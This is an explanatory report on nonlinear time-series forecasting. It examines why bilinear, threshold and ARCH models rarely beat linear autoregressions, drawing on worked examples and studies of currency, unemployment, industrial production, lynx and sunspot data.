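# Why bilinear, threshold and ARCH models gave only limited forecasting gains

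## Three nonlinear models and the claim that each fits only one pattern

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as quarterly economic growth or the yearly number of sunspots. A time-series model forecasts the next measurement from earlier ones. Since George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published their textbook in 1970, most forecasters have used linear models, in which the forecast is a fixed weighted sum of past values and sometimes of past shocks. Three families of nonlinear models appeared between 1978 and 1982. Clive Granger and Allan Andersen brought bilinear models into time-series analysis from control engineering, and Howell Tong developed threshold autoregressions. In both, the weights can change from one period to the next. Robert Engle introduced autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity, or ARCH, which lets the typical size of the shocks vary over time and can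 leave the weighted sum unchanged.

Bilinear, threshold and ARCH models can all reproduce features of real data that a linear model cannot, but their forecasts have seldom beaten linear ones by much. A common explanation, the specificity argument, is that each model suits one kind of nonlinear pattern and therefore does badly on a series with another kind. This sounds plausible, but there are several other explanations, and the forecasting record can help to tell them apart.

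### What a linear autoregression rules out

A linear autoregression (AR) forecasts a series as a fixed weighted sum of its own past values, and AR(p) uses p of them. An AR(1) for output growth, with made-up coefficients, looks like this:

yₜ = 0.2 + 0.6 yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is growth in quarter t, in percent, and εₜ is the shock, the part of that growth that cannot be predicted from the past. Shocks average zero, so they drop out of the forecast. After a quarter of 1.5% growth, the forecast is 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.1%. Putting 1.1 back into the equation gives 0.86% for the following quarter, and repeating the step gives 0.72%. Later forecasts approach the long-run average of 0.5%. After a quarter in which output shrank by 0.5%, the same steps give −0.1%, 0.14% and 0.28%.

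The two paths are mirror images. Growth of 1.5% is one point above the average and growth of −0.5% is one point below it, and both gaps shrink to 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22. A linear model cannot make a slump end faster than a boom fades. In their review *Forecasting economic and financial time-series with non-linear models*, Clements, Franses and Swanson (2003) give the business cycle as the obvious case where this symmetry looks wrong, since output growth in recessions has quite different properties from growth in expansions.

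Linearity also fixes the effect of a shock. A surprise of one percentage point raises the next forecast by 0.6 points whether the economy is booming or shrinking, and a surprise of two points raises it by twice as much. The shocks are also usually assumed to have constant variance, although the weighted sum doesn't require this. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the 95% band around the forecast is about two points either way, whether it follows a calm year or a crash.

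Tong drew up a similar list in 1983, and Kumar repeated it in *Some Recent Developments in Non-Linear Time Series Modelling* (1988). The list covers three kinds of data that linear models with normally distributed shocks fit poorly: strongly asymmetric series such as river flows, series with sudden large bursts at irregular times, and series that are irreversible in time, meaning that they behave differently when read backwards. For example, a series that climbs slowly and drops fast is irreversible.

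### The bilinear, threshold and ARCH equations

A bilinear model is an autoregression with added terms that multiply past values by past shocks. Franses (2025), in *The Story of a Model*, studied one of the simplest versions, which Granger and Andersen proposed in 1978:

yₜ = α yₜ₋₁ + β εₜ₋₁ yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

In a bilinear model, the weight on the last value changes with the last shock. Suppose α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and the last value was 2. With no shock, the forecast is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A shock of 1.5 raises the weight to 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9 and the forecast to 1.8, while a shock of −1.5 lowers the forecast to 0.6. An AR(1) with the same α would give 1.2 every time. The extra term can turn one large observation into a run of them, which is why Franses considers the model for unemployment, where large increases cluster in recessions.

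The shocks in the equation can't be observed, so the forecaster has to estimate them as the gaps between each observation and the forecast made for it one period earlier. This works only if the error from guessing the first shock dies away over time, a condition called invertibility. The model is also hard to spot, because a forecaster who looks only at autocorrelations, the correlations between the series and its own past, would see no reason to leave linear models. Franses notes that the model's autocorrelations have the same pattern as those of a linear model with one past value and one past shock.

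A threshold model uses one linear autoregression when a past value lies below a threshold and another when it lies above. With one lag and a threshold r, the equation is:

yₜ = a₁ + b₁ yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if yₜ₋₁ ≤ r, and yₜ = a₂ + b₂ yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if yₜ₋₁ > r

Each of the two states is called a regime, and the model's full name is self-exciting threshold autoregression (SETAR) because the series' own past determines which regime applies. In the output growth example, a model with a threshold at zero could keep the AR(1) when last quarter's growth was above zero and use 0.4 + 0.2 yₜ₋₁ when it was below. The forecast after 1.5% growth is still 1.1%, but the forecast after −0.5% is now 0.3% instead of −0.1%, so the economy rebounds at once. Threshold models can also produce limit cycles, which are oscillations that continue without any shocks. Kumar singled out this property as important for cyclical data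 in physics and biology. Forecasting more than one step ahead is harder because the regime two quarters from now depends on next quarter's unknown shock, and Clements and colleagues point out that such forecasts need simulation or numerical methods.

ARCH makes the variance of the next shock depend on the size of past shocks. In its simplest form, with σₜ² for the variance of εₜ given the past:

σₜ² = ω + a εₜ₋₁²

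A large surprise in either direction makes the next one likely to be large too. With ω = 0.5 and a = 0.5, the average variance is 1. After a quarter with no shock, the variance is 0.5 and a 95% band extends about 1.4 points either side of the forecast. After a shock of 3, the variance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 and the band extends about 4.4 points either side. The forecast itself does not change. If growth follows the AR(1) above with ARCH shocks, the forecast after 1.5% growth is 1.1% in both cases.

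Bilinear and threshold terms change the conditional mean, the expected value of the next observation given the past. ARCH changes the conditional variance, the expected squared deviation from that mean. When researchers score forecasts by how close they come to the next value, ARCH can help only indirectly, such as by improving estimates of the autoregression's coefficients.

### How a forecasting comparison works

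To compare two models, a forecaster splits the series by date. The earlier part is used to choose the model and estimate its coefficients, and the later part, the out-of-sample period, is used only to score the forecasts. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives the typical size of the later part as about 20% of the data, or 40 quarters in a series of 200. Many studies re-estimate the model each time the forecast origin, the last observation available when a forecast is made, moves forward by one period.

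Studies usually score forecasts by the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the ratio of the nonlinear model's MSFE to a benchmark's is below 1, the nonlinear model did better. Published studies report percentage gains in either MSFE or its square root, the RMSFE. A ratio of 0.90 is a gain of 10% in MSFE but only about 5% in RMSFE.

Squaring also gives large errors extra weight. Suppose the benchmark misses by 1, −2 and 1 over three quarters, and the nonlinear model by 1.5, −1 and 1. The MSFEs are 2 and 1.42, a ratio of 0.71. The whole gain comes from the second quarter, since the nonlinear model did worse in the first and no better in the third. The same thing can happen with 40 forecasts, where it is harder to see, so a ratio slightly below 1 may be luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a widely used test of equal accuracy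 in 1995 to deal with this problem.

Beating a poor benchmark is little evidence that a model forecasts well, so the choice of benchmark matters as much as the score. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, bases evaluation on testing against reasonable alternatives. The usual alternative is a linear autoregression for macroeconomic series, and often a random walk for prices and exchange rates. The random walk forecast is that the next value will equal the last one, with or without a constant drift.

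The models need to be scored on a separate period because a nonlinear model has a built-in advantage on the data used to estimate it. The threshold model above becomes an AR(1) when its two regimes have the same coefficients, and the bilinear model becomes one when β = 0. If the forecaster chooses coefficients to minimise squared errors, each nonlinear model therefore fits the estimation period at least as well as the AR(1), even if the series is linear.

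The extra coefficients can make forecasts of new data worse. According to a chapter in *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics*, more parameters reduce the error from approximating the true relationship but can increase the error from estimating it. Besides the variance of its shocks, an AR(1) has two coefficients to estimate, while the two-regime version has four and a threshold. If only 15% of the 160 quarters fall below that threshold, the lower regime's coefficients are estimated from 24 observations.

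The out-of-sample period may also contain little of the nonlinear behaviour that the model captures. Clements and colleagues cite Granger and Timo Teräsvirta, who argued in 1993 that smooth transition models (threshold models in which the regime changes gradually) will repeat their good fit out of sample only if that period also has nonlinear features. Tong similarly argued that the accuracy achievable in an individual forecast depends on where the series is at the forecast origin, and that a nonlinear model can cut the error substantially in certain "windows of opportunity". Averaging over all origins can hide these gains when many of the origins fall in quiet periods.

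### Where the specificity argument comes from

Early expectations for nonlinear models were high. In his 1988 survey, Kumar cited two studies in which Neville Davies and Joseph Petruccelli tested real series for nonlinearity. They classed 15% of 234 series as nonlinear in one study and 67 of 160 (42%) in the other. The gap suggests that how often nonlinearity was found depended a good deal on the data and the test. Kumar also said that predictions improved considerably when nonlinear models replaced linear ones.

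The same survey presents the idea behind the specificity argument as a requirement. Kumar repeated Tong and K. S. Lim's 1980 list of what a useful nonlinear model should offer. It should be general enough to capture some nonlinear phenomena, and its overall predictions should improve on those of a linear model. He also observed that none of the available tests gave a basis for choosing among competing nonlinear models, so a forecaster could learn that a series was nonlinear without learning which of the three models to use.

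Four years later, *Some recent developments in non-linear time series modelling, testing and forecasting* (De Gooijer and Kumar, 1992) reviewed the strengths and weaknesses of many models and tests, with attention to their practical use and the problems of forecasting from them. According to Clements and colleagues, the review found no clear evidence that nonlinear models forecast better than linear ones, and in 2003 they suspected that little had changed since. As they report it, the finding describes the forecasting record but does not explain what caused it.

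The explanation that each model fits only one pattern came from researchers who were promoting neural networks, which are flexible functions whose form is estimated from the data. In the survey *Forecasting with artificial neural networks*, Zhang, Patuwo and Hu (1998) argued that a conventional nonlinear model requires the forecaster to specify the form of the relationship beforehand, and that any one form may be too narrow for the series at hand. In *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*, Zhang (2003) argued that models developed for specific nonlinear patterns bring only limited gains in general use because they cannot represent other kinds of nonlinearity. He proposed combining a neural network with a linear model.

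Later papers repeat the argument, often with little change. Singh (2009), in *Current Approaches in Neural Network Modeling of Financial Time Series*, wrote that parametric nonlinear models may do well in one situation but poorly in others, because one specification "may not be general enough to capture all the nonlinearities in the data". His three examples are ARCH, its extension GARCH and a related model of random variance. All three model the variance, so if they forecast the next price poorly, the reason may be that they were not designed to forecast it, rather than that they are too narrow. *Exchange Rate Forecasting Better with Hybrid Artificial Neural Networks Models* applies the argument to currencies. It claims that exchange rates show no specific nonlinear pattern, so a method that assumes few patterns in advance should have an advantage.

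Neural networks have this advantage because they are universal approximators. With enough parameters, they can approximate almost any relationship as closely as desired. Singh cites proofs from 1989 by Ken-ichi Funahashi and by Kurt Hornik and colleagues. These proofs establish what a network can represent, but not that a forecaster can find the right network from a few hundred noisy observations. *Forecasting with artificial neural networks* acknowledges in its abstract that the networks "embody much uncertainty".

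### What the argument predicts

The specificity argument combines three claims that can be true or false separately. One is that the gains were small. If so, MSFE ratios should be close to 1 across many series, whatever the reason.

If each model fits only one pattern, it should forecast poorly on series with other patterns. Simulated data give the cleanest test, because the researcher knows which process generated the series. A threshold model should forecast well when the data come from a threshold process and badly when they come from a bilinear one. On real data, the best nonlinear model should vary from series to series.

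The patterns may not be so separate. Maurice Priestley argued in 1980 that bilinear models can approximate any reasonable nonlinear relationship, which is almost the opposite of the claim that they fit only one pattern. Different models can also produce similar data. Franses notes that squared values in data from the simple bilinear model are correlated over time in much the same way as in data from GARCH, although the bilinear equation changes the mean and the GARCH equation changes the variance.

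The remaining claim is that the gains were small because the models fail outside their own patterns. If so, a model with the right form should forecast much better than a linear model. When the form is unknown, methods that assume no form should do clearly better than both the linear benchmark and the three older models. If a threshold model gains little even on data from a threshold process, a wrong choice of form cannot explain that small gain.

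Results for neural networks are harder to interpret. A network can fit many patterns and still forecast poorly, because it has many parameters and errors in estimating them may reduce accuracy more than its flexibility improves it. A network's success is also inconclusive if it had more data or more input variables than the models it was compared with. Chu and Zhang (2003) reported that most published studies favoured networks over simpler linear models, but also cited two in which networks did no better and one, on quarterly company earnings, in which they did worse.

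Other explanations of the small gains predict different results. In their 1990 work on exchange rates, Diebold and James Nason had already listed the wrong type of model as only one of several possible reasons. The main explanations compare as follows.

| Explanation of the small gains | What forecasting comparisons should show |
|---|---|
| Each model fits only one pattern | Large gains when the form is right; clear gains for methods that assume no form |
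| The nonlinearity is weak | Small gains even with the right form and a long series; little gain for flexible methods |
| Estimation error uses up the gain | Gains with known coefficients that shrink when the forecaster has to estimate them, and that grow with the length of the series |
| Regimes are rare or hard to predict | Gains at some forecast origins and almost none on average |
| Studies judge a variance model by its forecasts of the level | Little gain from ARCH for the next value, but a clear gain for its variance |

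Several of these can hold at once, and the answer may differ between the three models. Singh's survey includes a case that fits the second row better than the first. In 2000, Renate and Joaquin Sitte found that neural networks trained on the S&P 500 share index, with its trend removed, in effect produced random walk forecasts. They thought the reason might be the series itself rather than a limitation of the networks.

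Granger, one of the inventors of bilinear models, said in a 1997 interview that he did not expect them to have much of a future: "I do not see much evidence of them helping forecasting". By then, he and others had published forecasts for a small number of economic series, which show the size of the gains.

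## Bilinear models on currency in circulation and industrial production

Statisticians call a series white noise when all its autocorrelations are zero, and the best linear forecast of such a series is its average. Some white noise series can still be partly forecast from products of past values and past shocks, which made bilinear models attractive to forecasters. Few researchers published forecasts from these models, and the gains were mostly around 10% or less.

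### Forecasting a series with no autocorrelation

The general model that Granger and Andersen studied in 1978 adds many such products to an autoregression:

yₜ = μ + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + Σⱼ Σₖ βⱼₖ yₜ₋ⱼ εₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

The double sum multiplies each past value by each past shock, up to some maximum lags, and each product has its own coefficient. Four past values and four past shocks already give 16 products. Some versions also include past shocks on their own.

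Kock and Teräsvirta (2010), in *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models*, keep just one product to show that white noise can be forecastable:

yₜ = b yₜ₋₂ εₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The correlation between yₜ and yₜ₋₂ is zero because the shock that multiplies yₜ₋₂ is independent of it and averages zero. The correlation with yₜ₋₁ is also zero, because the sign of yₜ₋₂ determines whether yₜ tends to move with yₜ₋₁ or against it, and the two cases cancel out. The same reasoning applies to all longer lags, so a linear model has no correlations to use and always forecasts zero.

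A forecaster who knows b and the latest shock, εₜ, can do better by forecasting the next value, yₜ₊₁, as b yₜ₋₁ εₜ. If b = 0.5, yₜ₋₁ = 2 and εₜ = 1.5, the forecast is 1.5.

To find the average gain, let V be the variance of the series. The product term has variance b²σ²V and the new shock has variance σ², so

V = b²σ²V + σ², which gives σ² = (1 − b²σ²)V

The linear forecast is zero, so its MSFE is the variance V. The bilinear forecast's only error is the new shock, so its MSFE is σ². The bilinear model therefore lowers the MSFE by a fraction b²σ². With σ = 1, the reduction is 25% for b = 0.5 but only 4% for b = 0.2.

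The gain disappears two steps ahead. The value to forecast is b yₜ εₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₂, and the forecaster knows yₜ but not either shock, so the best forecast is again zero.

Even one step ahead, the gain is very uneven over time, because the forecast is far from zero only when both factors are large. If b is small and the shocks are normally distributed, the forecast is more than two standard deviations from zero in about 6% of periods, and these periods account for about 56% of the expected gain.

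### Estimating the shocks

In practice the forecaster has to recover the shocks from the data, one after another:

ε̂ₜ = yₜ − b yₜ₋₂ ε̂ₜ₋₁

The value used for the first shock is a guess, usually zero. The error in that guess is multiplied by −b yₜ₋₂ each period. With b = 0.5, the error shrinks when yₜ₋₂ is between −2 and 2 and grows when yₜ₋₂ is outside that range. For this value of b, the series has a standard deviation of about 1.15, so the error shrinks in most periods and soon becomes negligible.

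This series therefore meets the invertibility condition. Simple formulas for checking that condition exist only in special cases. According to Kock and Teräsvirta, forecasters usually have to check it numerically.

Large values also magnify any error from an inaccurate estimate of b. The estimated shocks are therefore least reliable during bursts, when the bilinear forecast differs most from the linear one.

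Kock and Teräsvirta add that these bursts are hard to distinguish from outliers. Franses measured how much each observation influenced a nonlinear regression for US unemployment and found that the nonlinearity was evident only in a few recession periods. Forecasters who clean their data first may remove such observations. *Forecasting Industrial Production with Linear, Nonlinear, and Structural Change Models* (Siliverstovs and van Dijk, 2003) replaced monthly growth rates more than three standard deviations from the mean. This affected at most six observations per country, but a bilinear model may depend on that few.

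### How much of the gain a threshold model recovers

The specificity argument implies that a threshold model should forecast this bilinear series badly. The size of the loss follows from the equation. The calculation below is original to this report and assumes a small b, normally distributed shocks and known coefficients.

When b is small, each shock is close to the value of the series in the same period, so the bilinear forecast of yₜ is approximately b yₜ₋₂ yₜ₋₁. The slope on yₜ₋₁ is then b yₜ₋₂, which changes continuously with yₜ₋₂.

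A threshold model that switches at yₜ₋₂ = 0 replaces this changing slope with two fixed ones. The best slope for positive yₜ₋₂ is the average of b yₜ₋₂ over positive values, which is bσ√(2/π), or about 0.8bσ. The best slope for negative yₜ₋₂ is the same number with a minus sign. Both models lower the MSFE by the variance of their forecasts:

- bilinear model: b²σ⁴
- threshold model: (2/π) b²σ⁴

The threshold model therefore recovers 2/π, or about 64%, of the gain. With b = 0.2 and σ = 1, its slopes are 0.16 and −0.16, and it lowers the MSFE by 2.5% instead of 4%.

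The choice of lags matters more than the model's form. If the threshold model switches regimes based on yₜ₋₁ and applies its slope to yₜ₋₁, it recovers none of the gain, because positive and negative values of yₜ₋₂ cancel out for any given yₜ₋₁. If it switches based on yₜ₋₁ but applies its slope to yₜ₋₂, it again recovers 64% of the gain.

The bilinear model's one remaining practical advantage is that it needs only one coefficient. With n observations, each estimated coefficient raises the MSFE by roughly 1/n of the shock variance. With 200 observations, a threshold model with two intercepts and two slopes loses about 2 percentage points, which nearly cancels its 2.5% gain. The bilinear model loses about 0.5 percentage points of its 4% gain. Using the wrong form does reduce the gain in this example, but much of the loss comes from estimating more coefficients.

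### Currency in circulation in Spain

The success that later writers usually cite is Maravall's (1983) forecast of the notes and coins in circulation in Spain. His paper, *An Application of Nonlinear Time Series Forecasting*, used data from the Bank of Spain, which set monthly targets for money supply growth. The bank subtracted a currency forecast from each target to see how much was left for bank deposits.

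In the 1982 working-paper version, Maravall fitted a linear model to ten-day averages from 1974 to 1980, with 36 observations a year. The comparison used 18 forecasts for the first half of 1981.

To look for nonlinearity, he squared the linear model's residuals, the parts of the series it failed to explain. In a linear series with normally distributed shocks, the autocorrelation of the squares equals the square of the original autocorrelation, so uncorrelated residuals should have uncorrelated squares. But the squared currency residuals were correlated at lags of one and two periods and at about a year, with autocorrelations of up to 0.2.

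The effect was much stronger in daily data, while the monthly data looked linear. Maravall expected this because averaging over longer periods brings data closer to a normal distribution. If the same holds for other economic series, monthly and quarterly figures contain less nonlinearity to model.

Only the product at the yearly lag proved useful. Writing aₜ for the residual of the linear model, scaled to a variance of 1, Maravall's forecasts used

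aₜ = −0.22 aₜ₋₃₆ εₜ₋₃₅ + εₜ

This model is the white noise example with both lags increased by 34 periods. The formula b²σ² gives an expected gain of about 5%, but the actual MSFE fell by close to 8%, or about 4% in RMSFE. The gain was virtually the same two and three periods ahead because the shock in the product is almost a year old, so the forecaster knows it long in advance.

Five of six other bilinear versions also improved on the linear forecasts, and one of them lowered the MSFE by 9.2%. Estimating the linear model differently raised the gain to more than 13%. Maravall thought that even an 8% gain mattered for monetary policy.

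But with only 18 forecasts, the measured gain would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, larger than the gain itself, even if the model were exactly right. Most of the improvement also came in the last two months, when currency fell unexpectedly and the linear forecasts were too high. Maravall concluded that the bilinear term had captured part of a run of unusual observations. The study is therefore better evidence that the model forecast one episode well than that it has a steady advantage.

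### Unemployment and industrial production

*Applied Econometric Time Series* (Enders, 2015) gives a bilinear equation that Philip Rothman estimated for US unemployment from 1948 to 1979. The equation's residual variance was 6.4% lower than that of a linear autoregression, but this measures fit in the estimation period rather than forecast accuracy.

Franses found an even smaller gain from a bilinear model of quarterly changes in US unemployment from 1950 to 2012. Its root mean squared error was 0.296, against 0.299 for an AR(1), a difference of about 2% in squared error. The bilinear model had little advantage in recessions either. In the first quarter of 1975, unemployment rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the bilinear model predicted 0.67 and the AR(1) predicted 0.63. In the first quarter of 2009, it rose by 1.4 points, and they predicted 0.56 and 0.57. These predictions are for the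 same period used to estimate the models, which should favor the bilinear model.

Franses's simulations help explain the small gains because their data come from a bilinear model. He generated series of 200 observations from the simple one-lag version, with a coefficient β = 0.2 on the product and a shock variance of 1. He repeated this 1,000 times for each value of α, the coefficient on the previous value. With the true coefficients, the bilinear model would have an error variance of 1. The table compares this with the average error variances for an AR(1) and for a bilinear model estimated in two steps, and shows the implied gains.

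| α | AR(1) error variance | Estimated bilinear error variance | Gain with true coefficients | Gain with estimated coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 18% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 10% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 7% | 5% |

Franses puts the potential gain at about 10% at most, which fits the lower two rows better than the first. Estimation removes about a quarter to a half of that gain. The errors again come from the estimation sample, so the gains on new data would probably be smaller still.

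A larger β would make the nonlinearity more valuable but the model harder to estimate. The variance of the series is finite only if α² + β²σ² is below 1, and finite higher moments require tighter limits on the parameters. With α = 0.6 and σ = 1, the fourth moment exists only for β up to about 0.45. Estimation becomes unreliable near these limits.

Industrial production was another natural test, since many theories of the business cycle are nonlinear. Byers and Peel (1995), in *Forecasting industrial production using non-linear methods*, compared bilinear and threshold models with standard autoregressions to see whether modelling the apparent nonlinearity in production could improve forecasts.

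Siliverstovs and van Dijk later ran a similar test on threshold and Markov-switching models, in which an unobserved regime changes at random. They forecast growth in monthly industrial production for seven large economies between 1976 and 2000, over horizons of one to twelve months. The nonlinear models rarely beat the linear autoregression at predicting growth itself. The study did not include bilinear models, but a strong bilinear effect should also have helped the threshold model if its lags were suitable.

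### Telling bilinear series from ARCH and threshold series

ARCH also produces correlated squares, the sign of nonlinearity in the Spanish data. Bera and Higgins (1993), in *ARCH and Bilinearity as Competing Models for Nonlinear Dependence*, note that some bilinear series, like ARCH series, have uncorrelated values. Since ARCH leaves the forecast of the next value unchanged, a forecaster who mistakes it for bilinearity will add a term with no predictive value.

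Andrew Weiss had pointed out the similarity between bilinear and ARCH models in 1986 and built equations that contained both. Bera and Higgins tested bilinear and GARCH models against each other on weekly dollar exchange rates from 1973 to 1985. At the 5% level, their 1993 tests rejected the bilinear model for all three currencies and GARCH for two. In their revised study, published under the same title in 1997, tests on three series rejected the bilinear model twice and never rejected GARCH. GARCH also did better in an out-of-sample forecasting exercise. The change in the GARCH results suggests that the two models are hard to tell apart.

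Checking the squares is also a weak way to find a small bilinear effect. In the white noise example, the squares have a lag-two autocorrelation of b²σ², equal to the forecasting gain. For b = 0.2, that is 0.04, which reaches two standard errors only with about 2,500 observations. A direct test of the product yₜ₋₂ yₜ₋₁ would need only about 100, but the forecaster would have to know which product to test.

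The results of other linearity tests depend just as much on the pattern in the data. *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models* (Lee, White and Granger, 1993) applied a range of tests to simulated series. The bilinear series followed yₜ = 0.7 yₜ₋₁ εₜ₋₂ + εₜ. The threshold series had a slope of 0.9 when the last value was between −1 and 1 and a slope of −0.3 otherwise. The table shows how often four of the tests rejected linearity in 1,000 series of 200 observations. On linear data, each test would reject linearity about 5% of the time.

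| Test | Bilinear series | Threshold series |
|---|---|---|
| White's information matrix test (correlation in functions of the residuals) | 99.5% | 4.2% |
| Neural network test (flexible functions of past values) | 58.0% | 79.8% |
| RESET test (powers of the linear forecast) | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| Tsay's test (squares and products of past values) | 39.3% | 4.2% |

White's test detected nonlinearity in almost every bilinear series but did no better than chance on the threshold series. Of the four tests, only the neural network test had much power against both patterns, though it was less successful than White's on the bilinear series. A forecaster who relied on one test could therefore miss a nonlinear pattern and never try the model that suited it.

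The bilinear pattern in this experiment was also far stronger than any in the economic studies. If the coefficient and shocks were known, the bilinear forecast would cut the MSFE by about 65%. High detection rates for such a series are weak evidence that the tests would detect a pattern with a potential gain of 5%. Lee and colleagues also tested five real series, including US unemployment and the dollar–yen exchange rate, and found signs of nonlinearity but could not rule out ARCH as the cause.

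### Bilinear models in 2025 and 2026

Economic forecasters now make little use of bilinear models. Franses could point to only a few forecasting studies, and in his two examples, both from 1986, bilinear models forecast slightly better than linear models in a few cases. In 2025 he concluded that a bilinear model that can be estimated properly is "barely relevant for forecasting".

Control engineers still study bilinear systems. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) studies how to learn their behaviour from data, including systems whose equations multiply an internal state by an outside input. Engineers can often set or measure that input, but someone forecasting a single economic series has to infer the corresponding shock from the series itself.

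## Threshold models on Canadian lynx and sunspot numbers

Threshold models became known through their use on two series with strong cycles, the number of lynx trapped each year in northwest Canada and the yearly number of sunspots. Tong and Lim (1980), in *Threshold autoregression, limit cycles and cyclical data*, fitted threshold models to both. In later tests, their sunspot model lowered the MSFE by about 19% one year ahead, but a linear autoregression did better several years ahead.

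### The lynx cycle and the solar cycle

The lynx series has 114 annual counts from the Mackenzie River district, from 1821 to 1934. According to *Data Mining in Canadian Lynx Time Series*, they first appeared in a 1942 paper by Elton and Nicholson. The catch ranges from 39 to 6,991 and peaks every nine or ten years. Because the peaks are sharp and the troughs are shallow, most analysts have followed Patrick Moran, who took logarithms (base 10) in 1953 and fitted an AR(2):

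xₜ = 1.05 + 1.41 xₜ₋₁ − 0.77 xₜ₋₂ + εₜ

Without new shocks, this model produces a cycle of about ten years whose amplitude shrinks by nearly three-quarters each time. Its rises and falls also last equally long on average, whereas the lynx population took longer to rise than to fall. A threshold model can reproduce both the lasting cycle and the asymmetry.

Population biology also gives a reason to expect a threshold. Clements and Smith (1997), in *A Monte Carlo study of the forecasting performance of empirical SETAR models*, describe a population in which births rise while numbers are below a critical size and decline above it. The effect is delayed because the young need time to mature. In a model described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Canadian lynx series*, the regime depends on whether the catch two years earlier was above or below about 1,300. The two-year delay fits the lynx's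 development, since a lynx is fully grown in the autumn of its second year. This reading assumes the number trapped is roughly proportional to the population.

The estimated threshold falls in a dip in the histogram, so there are too few observations nearby to learn much about what happens there. A gradual change between regimes might fit about as well as a sudden one.

The sunspot series is longer, with annual values from 1700, and has a cycle of about 11 years. Udny Yule introduced autoregressions in 1927 to study it. Clements and Smith point out that the physical process behind the solar cycle is not well understood, so a forecaster has to choose the delay and threshold from the data alone. Tong and Lim's model has a delay of three years and a threshold of 36.6 sunspots. Ghaddar and Tong (1981) first took square roots of the data in *Data Transformation and Self-Exciting Threshold Autoregression*,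 and their model has a delay of eight years and a threshold equivalent to about 47 sunspots.

### Fitting a threshold model

Once the forecaster has fixed the delay and the threshold, each regime is an ordinary linear regression. The usual method is therefore to try many combinations:

1. Choose a delay d and a threshold r. The candidates for r are the observed values, usually without the lowest and highest 15%, so that neither regime is left with too few observations.
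2. Divide the observations into two groups according to whether yₜ₋d is above r.
3. Run a least-squares regression in each group and add up the squared errors.
4. Repeat this for every delay and threshold, and keep the pair with the smallest total.
5. Repeat the search with different numbers of lags, and choose among the results with an information criterion, which penalises extra coefficients.

Di Narzo (2008), in *Nonlinear autoregressive time series models in R using tsDyn version 0.7*, works through this for the lynx. With two lags and a two-year delay, the best threshold is 3.31, or about 2,000 lynx:

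xₜ = 0.59 + 1.26 xₜ₋₁ − 0.43 xₜ₋₂ + εₜ if xₜ₋₂ ≤ 3.31

xₜ = 1.17 + 1.60 xₜ₋₁ − 1.01 xₜ₋₂ + εₜ if xₜ₋₂ > 3.31

The negative weight on the catch two years earlier more than doubles when that catch was large, which helps produce the steep falls after a peak.

The most common criterion is Akaike's (AIC). For n observations, k estimated parameters and an error variance of s², the AIC is n ln(s²) + 2k, and a lower value is better. The threshold model has s² = 0.0381 and seven parameters, including the threshold, so its AIC is 114 × ln(0.0381) + 14, or about −358. The AR(2) has an AIC of −334. The average percentage error in the logged catch is 5.6% for the threshold model and 6.8% for the AR(2), but these figures are for the years used to fit the models.

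The threshold is much less certain than it looks in the equations. It was about 1,300 lynx in the model with the biological interpretation and about 2,000 in this one. When Di Narzo let the program choose the delay as well, its best model had one lag in each regime, a three-year delay and a threshold of about 870. The match between the two-year delay and the age at which lynx mature therefore depends partly on which lags the modeller allows.

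AIC also doesn't allow enough for the search. It counts the threshold as one parameter, although Di Narzo's program tried 73 threshold values for each of three delays. Kumar cites a 1985 simulation study by Timo Teräsvirta and Ritva Luukkonen in which SBIC, a criterion with a heavier penalty, was clearly better at distinguishing threshold models from linear ones. Davies, Pemberton and Petruccelli (1988), in *An automatic procedure for identification, estimation and forecasting univariate self exiting threshold*, checked the effect of the search more directly by simulating linear series, running the same search on each and measuring how much the fit improved by chance.

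T. Subba Rao and M. M. Gabr fitted bilinear models to the lynx and sunspot series in the early 1980s and faced an even larger search. Their procedure starts with a linear autoregression and adds products of past values and past shocks in stages, using each set of estimates as the starting point for the next. It stops when the error variance rises, then selects the model with the lowest AIC. Kumar found the calculations tedious and noted that the criterion was only a "pseudo AIC" because the distribution of bilinear models is unknown.

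### Forecasting more than one step ahead

Putting the one-step forecast back into the equation gives the right two-step forecast for a linear autoregression but not for a threshold model. The earlier threshold model of output growth shows why:

yₜ = 0.4 + 0.2 yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if yₜ₋₁ ≤ 0, and yₜ = 0.2 + 0.6 yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if yₜ₋₁ > 0

After growth of −0.5%, the forecast for the next quarter is 0.3%. Putting 0.3 into the second equation gives 0.38% for the quarter after that. But growth next quarter will not be exactly 0.3%. If the shock is equally likely to be +1 or −1, growth will be either 1.3% or −0.7%, and the forecasts from those two points are 0.98% and 0.26%. The correct two-step forecast is their average, 0.62%. If the shocks are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the correct forecast is 0.56%.

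The expected value of a nonlinear function is generally not the function of the expected value. In a linear model, positive and negative shocks have opposite effects that cancel out, but in a threshold model they lead to different equations.

One solution is simulation. The forecaster draws random shocks, runs the model forward many times and averages the results. Another is numerical integration, which Davies and colleagues used. For a model with one lag, let f(y) be the one-step forecast, g the probability density of the shock and Pₘ(y) the forecast m steps ahead. Then P₁(y) = f(y) and

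Pₘ(y) = ∫ Pₘ₋₁(z) g(z − f(y)) dz

The integral averages the forecasts from every value z that the next observation could take, weighting each forecast by how likely its z is.

A long delay postpones the need for simulation. If the regime depends on the value d periods earlier, the forecaster already knows the regime for the next d periods and can use the linear equations directly. Ghaddar and Tong used an eight-year delay and their data ended in 1979, so their forecasts for 1980 to 1987 needed no simulation.

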